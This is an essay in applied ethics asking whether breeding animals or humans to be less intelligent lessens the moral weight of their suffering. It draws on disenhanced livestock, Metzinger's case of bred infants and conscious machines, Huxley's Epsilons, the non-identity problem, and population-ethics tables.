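An intelligence-based account also multiplies each animal's total by a weight that depends on its intelligence. If an ordinary pig has a weight of 0.1 and a duller one 0.05, their totals of −18 become −1.8 and −0.9. The breeder has apparently halved the badness of farming, although the two animals suffer equally. This result would hardly help Caplan. The line on Huemer's graph is almost flat up to the intelligence of a cow, so making a pig duller would barely change its weight.

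Rethink Priorities insists on separating capacity for welfare from moral status. A pig bred to be less intelligent may have a smaller capacity for welfare only because it lacks some pleasures, such as exploring. Someone who confuses the two ideas could conclude from this that the pig's pain counts for less.

Kagan has a serious argument for adjusting welfare for moral status. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 at most and a human's 100, and the mouse is at 9 and the human at 10. If we should help the worse-off first, the mouse has priority, although its life is almost as good as a mouse's life can be. Kagan finds this unacceptable. But the mouse isn't suffering. It lacks only goods that it could never have had. Someone could refuse to compensate it for those and still count its pain in full if it broke a leg.

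### Removing the suffering and keeping the intelligence

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposes a pig of normal intelligence that would still detect an injury but wouldn't mind it, which is almost the reverse of a pig bred to be less intelligent. The proposal relies on the difference between sensing a pain and finding it unpleasant. People with damage to the anterior cingulate, the region whose activity tracked unpleasantness in Rainville's volunteers, report that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Patients on morphine often say something similar.

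In Johansen, Fields and Manning's experiment, rats with similar damage behaved as this would predict. They reacted to an injection but did little to avoid the place where they got it. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews other experiments of this kind.

Shriver's proposal needs a genetic change because operating on every animal's brain would be impractical, and he describes two candidates. In one study, researchers bred mice without AC1 and AC8, two enzymes that help connections between neurons grow stronger after an injury. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate and to pressure, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the sore paw much less over the next few hours. Because other parts of the brain also use these enzymes, the researchers tested the role of the anterior cingulate by injecting it with a chemical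 that makes up for their loss, and the licking returned. In the other study, mice without a small protein called P311 also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but didn't learn to avoid the place where they had received formalin.

The results are promising, but the enzyme study mostly concerns lasting pain. A mouse might also lick less for reasons other than minding the pain less, and the P311 test depends on memory as well as dislike of pain. Shriver admits that the changes may not remove unpleasantness completely or work in larger mammals, and that fear, anxiety and depression might remain. An animal that didn't mind pain might also bruise itself more often.

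Altering the anterior cingulate could affect more than pain. Mother mammals without it stop responding to the cries of their young. Shriver sees a possible benefit, because dairy farmers take calves from their mothers about once a year and the cows show distress. Kazez (2009), in *Knock Out Meat*, treats the loss of bonding as a warning about side effects, and compares it to breeding dalmatians to be white, which also made them nervous. Both are right, because a cow that doesn't bond with her calf is spared distress when it is taken, but if she were allowed to keep it, she would lose one of the few good things in a cow's life.

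Shriver would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, and thinks meat grown from cells would be better than meat from either ordinary or engineered pigs. He defends engineered animals because he doesn't expect enough people to stop. He argues that even someone who believes in animal rights should prefer a farm that violates those rights but causes no suffering over one that violates them and also causes suffering.

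Derbyshire (2009), in *Why we shouldn't create pain-free animals*, complains that the proposal starts by exaggerating the equivalence of humans and animals. But a survey described on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre also found strong opposition to pain-free laboratory animals among vegetarians and members of animal protection groups, the people one would expect to care most about animal suffering.

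### Blind hens

Philosophers had already been arguing about a real example, hens with hereditary blindness, which researchers compared to sighted hens in the 1980s. According to Monsó and Hintze's *For their own good?*, the blind hens moved around less, were less prone to feather pecking and cannibalism, and laid more eggs on less feed. Feather pecking is a serious problem in large flocks, and Sandøe (2014) notes in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge* that the usual alternative, cages, leaves hens very little room to move.

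The philosopher Paul Thompson made the hens a test case for what he called "disenhancement". If all that matters is how each hen fares, and blind hens fare better in crowded barns, farmers should apparently switch to blind hens. Almost everyone finds this horrendous, but Thompson had trouble finding a good argument for that reaction. Utilitarians should welcome the reduction in suffering. Rights theorists can object to how farmers use hens, but they have difficulty explaining what is wrong with the blindness itself. Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault lies in the character of people who would do such a thing. The Online Ethics Center quotes his comparison of disenhancement to giving assembly line workers aspirin instead of better working conditions.

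Blind hens may not be better off. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, found that blind chicks pecked at the air, gazed upwards and walked in circles. They also weighed less than sighted chicks, although isolation seemed to stress them less. The researchers concluded that blindness probably harms their welfare. But the study used small groups of young birds, so blind hens might still do better than sighted ones in a crowded barn. The puzzle remains either way, since Thompson could stipulate a hen that benefits from blindness.

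Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote about the genetic engineering of farm animals, proposed that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been without the engineering, and ideally better off. This rule sensibly forbids breeding animals for faster growth if the growth cripples them. But because it takes the parents' conditions as the standard, it would allow a less intelligent pig to be kept in a crate as long as it suffered no more than its crated parents.

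The philosopher Clare Palmer noticed that the non-identity problem arises for hens too. A sighted hen would have been a different bird, so breeding a hen blind neither harms nor benefits her if her life is worth living. If farmers fed hens a chemical that blinded their existing embryos, each chick would have lost its sight. Yet most people see little moral difference between the two methods.

Rollin's rule can still be defended if it compares populations instead of individuals. A flock with less suffering would then count as better, even though no individual animal is better off. Utilitarians can accept that more easily than rights theorists can. Palmer's point applies to breeding a duller pig, which may wrong no pig, but not to castrating it without anaesthetic, which hurts a pig that already exists and could have been spared the pain.

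### Whether disenhancement is a step forward

Later defenders mostly argue that a partial improvement is better than none. Devolder and Eggel (2019), in *No Pain, No Gain?*, propose gene-edited laboratory animals that suffer less from pain. They compare this to giving methadone to people addicted to drugs while also trying to prevent addiction. In response to the worry that using such animals would delay the end of animal experiments, they argue that improving the lives of enslaved people was right even if it might have delayed abolition.

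Devolder and Eggel also describe a practice that rests on the assumption that less intelligent animals suffer less. European rules tell scientists to replace animals in research where they can, and some people count it as replacement when scientists use a cognitively "lower" animal instead of a "higher" one, because they believe the lower animal suffers less. On that reading, Devolder and Eggel say, making research animals less intelligent so that they suffer less would also count. That holds only if the animals would in fact suffer less, which a poor score on a learning test can't establish.

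Monsó and Hintze agree that farming animals that don't suffer would be better than the present situation, but think changing the animals is the wrong goal. They imagine a pig called Wilbur, altered as an embryo so that he never feels pain, fear, boredom or any other unpleasant state. Wilbur might also miss some pleasures, since absorption in a difficult task, for example, may require the ability to find it frustrating. They would rather give an ordinary pig something interesting to do. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) objects instead that disenhancement damages the relationship between farmers and their animals, and draws parallels with disenhancing humans.

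The criticism about pleasure is fair, but it matters little for a pig that will spend its life in a crate. It matters much more if engineering keeps crates in use for longer. Hiekel and Ach (2025), in *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, think it probably would, but they don't reject all such projects. They first ask whether the altered animals are better off than their parents' generation. Featherless chickens fail this test because they tolerate heat but are exposed to cold, rain and injury. If a project passes, they ask whether it is a tolerable step towards treating animals' interests equally. It would be hard to show that a less intelligent pig with the same capacity for pain is better off than its parents' generation, and creating one would be a strange step towards equal treatment.

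Nobody seems to be breeding pigs commercially to be less intelligent. Current work on gene-edited farm animals aims for traits such as disease resistance in pigs and bird flu resistance in chickens. The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* reports that 70 genetically altered pigs and 925 chicks were among the animals born in 2025 at Roslin, the only British organisation editing farm animals' genes. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported in 2025 that important parts of England's rules for edited animals remained unsettled, and that the public would be more likely to accept editing that clearly benefits the animal.

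### What the farmer would see

Suppose a breeder produces pigs that learn slowly, rarely explore, and feel pain as sharply as their ancestors did. Fewer of them might chew the bars of their pens, and this could partly reflect a real improvement in welfare, since less intelligent pigs may be less bored. But some useful signs of suffering would also disappear. Pigs that can't remember which worker hurt them won't back away when that worker returns, and if they can't learn to press a lever, researchers can't use one to measure how hard they would work to get out.

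Breeding pigs to be less intelligent would make the farm look calmer, and customers who believe that unintelligent animals hardly suffer would have less reason to ask what happens to the piglets. But cutting the piglets would hurt them as much as before, whereas an anaesthetic would reduce the pain whatever their intelligence.

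## A proposal to breed cognitively disabled infants

In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives a grant application. The applicants want to use gene technology to breed human infants with particular cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits, and then study their psychological development. They say that the research is urgent and could help to cure psychiatric diseases. Hardly anyone would accept such a plan for human infants, however good the reasons, even though some people think that breeding less intelligent pigs might make farming less bad. Metzinger has relied on this widespread rejection since 2003, when he put an early version of the case in his book *Being No One*.

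Metzinger expects everyone to reject the application immediately. He uses it as a warning about conscious machines, because he thinks the first ones would be faulty in similar ways and would suffer. He thinks suffering is what matters in both cases. But the application mentions deficits, not suffering, and many people with severe deficits are content. The committee would surely be right to refuse, but perhaps for a reason other than suffering.

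### What is wrong with the proposal

The scientists would risk making the infants suffer. They would also create human beings as research tools and disable them on purpose, and the infants would have nobody to speak for them. We can test these objections by changing the proposal so that only some apply.

Suppose the applicants could guarantee that the infants would be content. They would grow up in loving homes, with no more pain than other children, and the research would consist of filming them at play. Most committees would probably still refuse. Some members might not believe the guarantee, but even those who did would have reason to object to how the applicants were using the children.

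Breeding infants for research seems wrong even if they aren't disabled. Most people would object if scientists bred infants with typical abilities purely to study how they develop. Yet committees approve studies that follow disabled infants who already exist, as long as the parents agree and the risk is small. The filming might be identical in both kinds of study, so the wrong seems to lie in creating a child to supply data.

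To consider the deliberate deficit on its own, suppose no scientists are involved. A couple having a child by IVF ask the clinic for an embryo with the same deficits because they believe they could give such a child a happy life. Many people would object, but the non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom the couple would have wronged.

Metzinger emphasizes representation. In the 2003 version, which Gamez quotes in *Machine Consciousness*, he says that the first conscious machines would have no political lobby and no representative on any ethics committee. Having nobody to speak for the infants makes a committee more likely to approve a bad proposal, but it isn't what makes the proposal bad. If the infants had a guardian who could veto the research, a good guardian would do so, and would need a reason other than the lack of a guardian.

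Finally, suppose somebody proposes, for no research purpose, to create infants with typical intelligence who will be in severe pain all their lives. Any committee would reject the proposal. Now suppose the infants will have the same pain but only the intelligence of a cow. The second proposal doesn't seem any more acceptable than the first, although on Caplan's graph the pain would be about a millionth as bad.

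The last column of the table is a guess at what most people would say.

| Proposal | Severe suffering | Created for research | Deliberate cognitive deficit | Likely reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metzinger's application | Possible | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Content infants | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Typical infants bred for study | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Couple choosing an embryo | No | No | Yes | Divided |
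| Typical infants in constant pain | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Infants with a cow's intelligence in constant pain | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

So suffering is enough to justify a refusal, but a committee can have good reason to refuse even when there is no suffering. Metzinger's case therefore can't show that suffering is all that matters. The last two rows are more useful for deciding whether intelligence affects how much pain matters. *Conscious AI is Artificial Slavery* (Edelman, 2026) quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit explains why it might not. Parfit thinks we should relieve people's suffering because it is bad for them to be in that state, not because their rationality is valuable. He thinks we have similar reasons to relieve the suffering of animals and of humans with no rational abilities.

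### The principle and its exception

Metzinger concludes from the case that people should not deliberately create conscious suffering in artificial beings, or even risk creating it, "unless we have good reasons to do so". He intends this principle for machines and for beings that are part biological and part artificial, but the same reasoning would apply to an engineered human.

The exception for "good reasons" fits badly with the grant application. The applicants hope to cure psychiatric diseases, which is about as good a reason as medical research can offer. If the committee should still refuse, a large benefit to other people can't be enough. Metzinger gives examples of suffering that people impose for the sufferer's own good, such as vaccinating a child. It would be sensible to limit "good reasons" to such cases, but then the exception would hardly ever allow anyone to create a being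 that will suffer, because an infant who doesn't exist yet, unlike the vaccinated child, has no need of protection.

The principle is based on a view that Metzinger calls moderate negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering is more urgent than increasing happiness. A radical version, in which nothing else matters, could oblige people to quickly kill anyone who would otherwise have even one more unwanted experience. The moderate version adds individual rights, and its aim is to minimise only the suffering that nothing can compensate for.

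The committee needs those rights in order to refuse. Suppose the research would create 100 infants who each suffer −50, for a total of −5,000, and would lead to a treatment that spares 10,000 patients −10 each, for a total of −100,000. If only the amount of suffering matters, the committee should fund the research. Metzinger's view that human pleasure can't compensate for a machine's suffering presumably extends to the infants, but it doesn't forbid the research, because the treatment would relieve suffering rather than provide pleasure. A right not to be created as a research tool would forbid it, and such a right is closer to Regan's view than to Singer's.

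Metzinger uses an imaginary deal to support giving priority to suffering. You go through an hour of the worst suffering your brain can produce, then get two hours of the greatest possible pleasure, with no after-effects. If each minute of suffering counts as −1 and each minute of pleasure as +1, the deal is worth −60 + 120 = +60, so a simple utilitarian should accept. Many people would refuse, but perhaps only because the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure. If each minute of suffering counts as −3, the deal is worth −180 + 120 = −60, and even someone who gives suffering no special priority should refuse.

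A better argument, from Metzinger's *Suffering* (2016), is that suffering comes with an urgent wish for change, while happy people seldom have an urgent wish to be even happier. This difference doesn't depend on intelligence. A cow with a burned leg badly wants the pain to stop, but a contented cow probably has no strong wish to be more contented.

Low intelligence may even make suffering harder to compensate for. Metzinger points out that people can endure a lot of suffering when they see it as part of a larger plan, as athletes do in training. Like a dog at the vet, an infant with severe cognitive deficits cannot see a painful test that way.

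Metzinger also asks whether it would be ethical to create robots with no wish to go on existing, and leaves the question open. The grant applicants could ask the same about their infants. If the infants had no such wish, killing them at the end of the study would not frustrate a wish to live. This might weaken one objection to killing them, but they could still lose a good future, and the objection to hurting them would be as strong as before.

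### Whether a very simple mind can suffer

The principle is useful only if people know which beings can suffer. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes four necessary conditions for suffering that apply to humans, animals and machines.

1. The being is conscious.
2. It has a "phenomenal self-model", a conscious representation of itself, and so it feels the pain as its own.
3. Some of its states have negative valence, and it wants them to end.
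4. Those states are "transparent", which means that the being can't experience them as something its own mind is producing. They seem simply real, in the way that someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass.

The human with a cow's intelligence and a burned forearm is conscious by stipulation. This person easily meets the third condition, because Metzinger requires only that a being want the experience to stop, not that it understand its own preferences.

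Low intelligence probably makes the fourth condition easier to meet. Someone who realises during a nightmare that it is only a dream gains some distance from the fear, but this takes extra mental work. Agarwal and Edelman (2020) explore whether a conscious machine could avoid suffering by recognising its own states as representations, though this would use more computing power. Most humans can't escape the pain of a burn this way, and a human with a cow's mind would be even less likely to manage it.

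Metzinger writes that suffering presupposes self-consciousness, which is also one of the usual requirements for being a person. But he requires only a rudimentary self-model, which is much simpler than thinking about oneself and may consist of little more than the feeling of being a body in a particular place. He says that a robot with no control over its attention, no symbolic reasoning and no social understanding could meet all four conditions. He also thinks it conceivable that artificial beings of fairly low intelligence could suffer intensely.

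A being doesn't need memory to suffer either. Metzinger's smallest unit of suffering is a single moment in which a being feels something bad as its own. McMahan's unconnected individual, whose mind has no links between one moment and the next, could therefore suffer if it had some sense of itself in each moment.

A human with a cow's mind almost certainly meets the four conditions, but a human with an insect's mind might not. Children born without a cortex are also difficult to classify. Few of these children seem to touch or rub a part of the body that hurts, perhaps because they don't feel the pain as located there or can't control their arms well enough to reach it.

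It is also unclear whether the second condition is correct. Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, says that sentience need not include a self-model, but uses "sentience" to mean any awareness of the environment, whether or not it feels good or bad. If a being could feel a burn as awful without feeling it as its own, that seems like a reason to stop the burn. Metzinger would say that such a being isn't suffering. He cites evidence that humans sometimes have conscious experiences without a sense of self, but people who briefly lose that sense may be a poor guide to a being that never had one.

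Metzinger wants people to err on the side of caution by giving moral consideration to anything with even a rudimentary self-model. But he also says a being that fails any one of the conditions cannot suffer. If the second condition is wrong, people who rely on it could hurt some very simple beings without realising it. A cautious committee should be as unsure about the conditions as about which beings meet them.

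### From infants to machines

Metzinger predicts that the first conscious machines would be half-blind and half-deaf, move badly, and have many negative emotions because they kept failing to regulate themselves. Their makers might not recognise these emotions. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that taking an incalculable risk of this size is unethical.

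Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, asks for "exceptional caution and humility" but doesn't repeat the call for a ban. He thinks the most immediate risk is that many people will wrongly believe machines are conscious. Edelman still supported a moratorium in 2026.

Critics have mostly attacked the prediction. In *The AI ethics hoax*, Crane denies that machines will ever be conscious. The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks they might be, but says in a University of Cambridge article that their consciousness could be neutral. A self-driving car, for example, might see the road without feeling good or bad about it. Gamez thinks engineers are very unlikely to build systems with neutral or pleasant states without first building some with painful ones.

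Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that there is no evidence that artificial minds would suffer as natural ones do. Krzanowski also mistakenly takes Metzinger to claim that every conscious system suffers, but the four conditions allow for conscious systems that can't. Metzinger can defend a ban by pointing to a serious risk, without proving that machines would suffer. But the objection does count against Metzinger's more specific prediction that the first conscious machines would have many negative emotions, because nobody has data on conscious machines.

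The comparison with infants doesn't fill the gap, because having a deficit is different from suffering from it. A child born blind may not miss sight. A deficit causes suffering when it keeps a being from getting something it needs or wants, as when an infant can't swallow properly and goes hungry. An infant who will never learn to count may not be distressed by that. Of the deficits in the application, the purely intellectual ones may be the least likely to cause suffering directly.

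The comparison with infants may also make the machines seem more horrifying than they should. Much of the disgust people feel at the application comes from the idea of scientists deliberately disabling human babies. The machines would not be babies, and their faults would be engineering mistakes. But their makers might still use them as tools and cause them pain, and the objections to treating infants this way would also apply to the machines if they could suffer.

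## Creating a population of such beings

Metzinger describes an application to breed a few infants with cognitive deficits, but the government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) breeds such people by the million. Its lowest caste, the Epsilons, are stunted before birth to suit them to menial work. The embryos grow in bottles, and technicians slow the pump to give Epsilons less oxygen, which damages the brain first and then the skeleton. A technician tells visiting students that "we don't need human intelligence" in Epsilons. He regrets only that their bodies take eighteen years to become fit for work, and hopes to make them grow up as fast as cows.

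Mustapha Mond, one of the novel's rulers, says he doesn't make everyone as clever as the highest caste, the Alphas, because an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's job, while an Epsilon doesn't experience the work as a sacrifice. The lower castes do seven and a half hours of easy work a day, followed by games, sex and a drug, and he says they are happier than the people above them. The rulers once gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas. Within six years the Alphas were fighting a civil war, which killed 19,000 of them.

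Mond undermines this defence when he says that the rulers could cut working hours to three or four a day and synthesise all the food, but don't, partly because leisure makes the lower castes restless. The state therefore breeds Epsilons to do work that it preserves partly to keep them occupied. But if he is right that they are happy, it is hard to say what harm anyone has done them. Epsilons can operate machines, so they are far more intelligent than a human with a cow's mind, and they seem to suffer little.

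### Damaging an embryo and choosing one

Huxley's hatchery gives its Epsilons both an Epsilon heredity and an Epsilon environment, and morally these may be very different. The slow pump, which is part of the environment, damages an embryo that already exists and could have grown up cleverer. The hatchery chooses the heredity before there is an embryo. If it had used a different egg and sperm, this Epsilon wouldn't have been cleverer, because somebody else would have existed instead.

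McMahan (2005), in *Causing Disabled People to Exist and Causing People to Be Disabled*, calls a choice that determines which of two individuals will exist a "different-child choice". In his main example, a woman takes an aphrodisiac that destroys the egg she has just released, makes her release another, and damages the new one. As a result, her child is disabled but has a life worth living. Without the drug she would have had a different child, so she hasn't made her actual child worse off. McMahan thinks, as most people do, that it was still wrong to have a disabled child instead of another child for the sake of her sexual pleasure.

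McMahan uses the case of a woman who causes herself to have a disabled child to challenge people who want to stop parents from screening for disability. If the reason against causing oneself to have a disabled child is strong enough to condemn the woman, it should be strong enough to permit parents to avoid having one. His opponents could reply that the woman causes the disability, whereas parents who decline screening merely allow it. But these opponents think that parents are obliged to allow it. McMahan asks how people could be obliged to allow an outcome but forbidden to cause it by otherwise acceptable means.

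The argument assumes that the woman's act is wrong because of its outcome. Someone could instead blame her for caring so little about what her child's life would be like. That person could condemn her and oppose screening without contradiction, and could criticize a hatchery that chooses embryos for their usefulness on similar grounds.

On McMahan's view, nobody exists until the foetal brain can support consciousness, at 22 to 30 weeks, so a severe enough injury before then might cause a different person to come into existence rather than harm anyone. If so, a technician who starves an embryo of oxygen in the third month harms no one, but one who does it in the eighth month badly harms somebody, even if the two resulting adults have identical minds. McMahan finds it very hard to accept that the early injury could be permissible, and the example is a good reason to doubt that an act is wrong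 only if it makes someone worse off.

Anyone who thinks that disability is not bad in itself will find even the later injury difficult to condemn. The disabled lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson rejected the assumption that disabled people are inherently worse off. People who share her view can still say that disabling an adult is wrong because it disrupts the victim's plans, forces them to adapt, overrides their autonomy and violates their body. McMahan argues that none of these reasons applies to a foetus, which has no plans or autonomy. Surgery on a foetus violates the later person's right over their body only if that person has reason to object to the result, and they have no such reason if disability is not bad in itself.

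Mond could use the same reasoning, because an Epsilon has never had another life to adjust from. Anyone who condemns the slow pump for what it does to the Epsilon has to say that the Epsilon's life is worse for lacking certain abilities, however contented the Epsilon is. McMahan thinks that using some mental abilities is good in itself, though he doesn't defend this in the article. He argues that a person with every disability would clearly have a worse life, mostly because the bad effects of each disability add up. That seems right, but Johnson could accept it and still say that a person with one disability, and with other pleasures and abilities to compensate for it, needn't be worse off than anybody else.

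### What could be wrong if nobody is worse off

The woman whose genome was designed for a simple mind could not have existed with any other kind of mind, so if her life is worth living, the non-identity problem applies to her in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a troubling example of that problem from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none.

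Almost everyone finds a contract to sell a child into slavery outrageous, for reasons unrelated to the child's intelligence. If the buyer also paid for the child to be made too simple to mind being a slave, that would spare the child some misery but hardly make the contract more acceptable. The hatchery in Huxley's *Brave New World* does something very similar when it produces workers too simple to mind their servitude.

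Some philosophers conclude that such choices are not wrong. David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare a life with never existing, so even someone whose life is dreadful cannot complain of having been created. David Boonin limits this conclusion to lives worth living. He thinks people misjudge these cases because a low quality of life nearly always means somebody has been made worse off, and they forget that here it doesn't. This may explain some of the reaction, but according to the encyclopedia, people who have the difference clearly in mind still object. Heyd's view has the much worse consequence that engineers who designed a human to be in agony from birth to death would not have wronged that human.

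Others judge outcomes without asking who is better or worse off. Suppose a typical life, taken as a whole, has a welfare of 50, the engineered woman's life has a welfare of 6, and a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If the engineers could have made a typical child instead, they have made the world worse by 44. But if they would otherwise have made nobody, they have made it better by 6, at least if only the sum of welfare matters. So this reply gives grounds for condemning the engineers only when a typical child was the alternative, and none for condemning a hatchery that makes Epsilons in addition to its Alphas.

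In *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities*, McMahan rejects claims like "the engineers violated the woman's rights by creating her." If causing someone to exist with a disability violated that person's rights, he argues, then saving a baby's life with a treatment that caused the same disability would also violate the baby's rights. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the baby already exists and needs saving, whereas nobody needed the engineers to create the woman.

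In McMahan's *Wrongful Life*, a careless doctor assures a couple that they run no risk of passing on a genetic defect, and they conceive a child with a fairly severe cognitive impairment. With a correct test, they could have avoided having this child and perhaps had a different one. Most courts reject claims on behalf of such a child, because negligence law usually requires that the negligence made the victim worse off.

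Other philosophers focus on people's reasons for creating someone. This approach fits the Epsilons best, because it condemns the hatchery for limiting people's minds to make them useful and docile, whether the alternative was an Alpha or nobody. It also explains why a couple who choose an embryo with the same limits, and mean to love the child, seem less bad even if they are mistaken. *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem* makes the related complaint that the usual debate takes too narrow a view of what matters in decisions made before conception. But motives can't be all that matters, because creating a human designed for lifelong agony would be terrible even if the designers meant well.

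### Lives worth living and lives that are not

The harm to the person is much easier to identify in the case of agony. McMahan says that the objections to creating a disabled person are strongest when the life would be "worth not living", meaning that the bad in it decisively outweighs the good. He adds that such lives are rare, and that some people doubt whether a mere lack of abilities could ever make a life that bad. Unrelieved pain certainly could, even if low intelligence probably couldn't.

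McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, explains how such a life can be bad for someone who would otherwise not have existed. The harm is "noncomparative", meaning that the life is bad for the person because of what it contains, without comparison to anything else. This answers Heyd, because we can know that a toothache is bad for the person who has it without asking how good it would be never to have been born.

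According to the procreation asymmetry, which Frick defends, there is a strong reason not to create an engineered human who will be in agony, but no reason to create a contented Epsilon just because the Epsilon will be contented. Neither claim refers to intelligence. On this view, Mond can cite his Epsilons' happiness when someone accuses him of making them miserable, but their happiness isn't a reason to create them.

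McMahan (2013), in *Causing people to exist and saving people's lives*, doubts that there can be a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. If creating a miserable person is bad for that person, creating a happy one should be good for that person, and there should be some reason to do it. McMahan accepts that there is such a reason, so he has to ask whether it could ever outweigh the reason to save somebody who already exists. That possibility is alarming if a hatchery can produce happy Epsilons by the thousand, because creating them might then take priority over saving existing people.

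The asymmetry has its own problem with groups that include both happy and miserable lives. Suppose engineers create 10,000 simple humans, of whom 9,990 are contented and ten, through a design flaw, are in constant agony. Under the asymmetry, the agony of the ten is a strong reason against the project and the contentment of the rest is no reason for it, so the engineers should stop. The same reasoning would forbid having babies at all, since a few of any ten thousand ordinary babies will probably have miserable lives. A defender can reply that the happiness of most can make up for the misery of a few without being a reason to create anyone. The defender must then say how much happiness makes up for how much misery, and whether it matters who is happy and who suffers.

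### Two worlds

Suppose World A contains 1,000 typical humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and World B contains 10,000 engineered humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 6. Everyone in both worlds has a life worth living. The total view ranks worlds by the sum of welfare, and the average view ranks them by welfare per person. On the critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a fixed level. We set that level at 10 and subtract it from each person's welfare before adding. In the last column, the engineered humans have a status weight of 0.1.

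| View | World A | World B | World B with a weight of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 | 10,000 × 6 = 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Average | 50 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Critical level of 10 | 1,000 × (50 − 10) = 40,000 | 10,000 × (6 − 10) = −40,000 | −4,000 |

Only the unweighted total view ranks World B above World A. This is a mild form of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If the engineered humans had a welfare of only 1, it would take just over 50,000 of them to exceed World A's total welfare.

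The status weight raises the number of engineered humans needed to outweigh World A, but with any weight above zero, a large enough population still does. With a weight of 0.1, it takes just over 500,000 of them at a welfare of 1, and a smaller weight requires more. The repugnant conclusion also arises when everyone involved is a typical human, and a weight for low intelligence makes no difference in that case.

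The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has a drawback. Suppose we add the people of World B to World A and nobody in World A loses anything. The total is now 110,000 shared among 11,000 people, so the average falls from 50 to 10. On the average view, this is much worse than World A alone, although the only change is that 10,000 more people have lives worth living.

Critical levels lead to a different absurdity, the sadistic conclusion. World B, with ten thousand people whose lives are worth living, scores −40,000. A thousand typical humans in misery at −29, whose lives are worse than nothing, score 1,000 × (−29 − 10) = −39,000, so they rank slightly higher under this view. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that critical-level views can't avoid some sadistic conclusions and some repugnant ones.

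It also matters when we apply the weight. In the table, we subtract the critical level first. If we weighted welfare first, an engineered human with a splendid life at 99 would count as 9.9, which is below the critical level of 10. Creating that person would then make the world worse, a result nobody should want.

### A lower bar for simpler lives

A simple being may need less welfare for its existence to be a good thing. *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida, 2022) examines views on which humans and animals have different critical levels. Earlier writers had set the human level higher, arguing that humans can care about their past and future as parts of one life and mice can't. If we keep 10 for typical humans and use 0 for engineered ones, World B scores 60,000 and World A 40,000, so the simpler population again ranks higher.

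Cato and Ishida object to the lower bar by imagining the "Eloi", humans with much less cognitive capacity than actual humans. If the Eloi had a lower critical level, a life with a welfare of 6 would make the world better if an Eloi lived it and worse if a typical human did. They find this quite implausible. They argue that if abilities matter here at all, the less able life should be less valuable.

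The lower bar would also favor stunting embryos, as the technicians do in Huxley's hatchery. Suppose a worker will have a welfare of 6 whether or not the technicians stunt the embryo. The life of a typical human with that welfare would make the world worse by 4, while the life of a stunted one would make it better by 6. Stunting the embryo would therefore improve the world by 10 without making anyone happier.

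Setting a higher welfare threshold for the simpler beings brings back the sadistic conclusion. Cato and Ishida prove that if the two thresholds differ and neither is negative, a view of this kind avoids the repugnant conclusion about animals only if it implies the sadistic one. Their proof holds even if the view gives human welfare extra weight. They would rather accept the sadistic conclusion than the repugnant one.

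They also describe a view that avoids both by ranking worlds according to how humans fare and considering animals only to break ties. They acknowledge the objection that this view is speciesist. If we gave typical humans the same priority over engineered ones, the slightest headache in one typical human would matter more than agony in ten thousand engineered humans.

### Where to put the suffering

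So far everyone has had a life worth living. Suppose instead that a government wants workers to clear toxic waste, and that the work is so painful that their lives will not be worth living. It can create 1,000 typical humans, each with a lifetime welfare of −100, or 10,000 engineered humans, each with a lifetime welfare of −50, who learn slowly and have to work in larger teams. The right-hand column shows how bad the second plan is at different status weights.

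| Weight given to engineered humans | 1,000 typical humans at −100 | 10,000 engineered humans at −50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100,000 | −500,000 |
| 0.5 | −100,000 | −250,000 |
| 0.2 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| 0.1 | −100,000 | −50,000 |
| One millionth | −100,000 | −0.5 |

If all suffering counts in full, the second plan is five times worse than the first. At a weight of 0.1, it is half as bad. The two plans are equally bad at a weight of 0.2, so a mild hierarchist who counts a person's suffering double would still reject the second plan. In Huemer's graph of Caplan's view, minds as simple as a cow's have a weight of about a millionth. At that weight, the ruined lives of ten thousand people would together matter less than one typical human's twinge of −1.

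A discount for low intelligence therefore gives the government a reason to cause more suffering, as long as the suffering goes to people designed to count for less. As with the duller pigs, it also rewards making the workers duller. Suppose their weight is 0.1, and a painkiller would halve their suffering. The painkiller would improve the plan's score from −50,000 to −25,000. If the engineers instead made the next batch so dull that the weight fell to 0.01, the score would improve to −5,000, though every worker would suffer as much as before. Making the workers duller would thus improve what Rethink Priorities call "status-adjusted welfare" more than giving them a painkiller would, so it seems a poor measure of how bad their suffering is.

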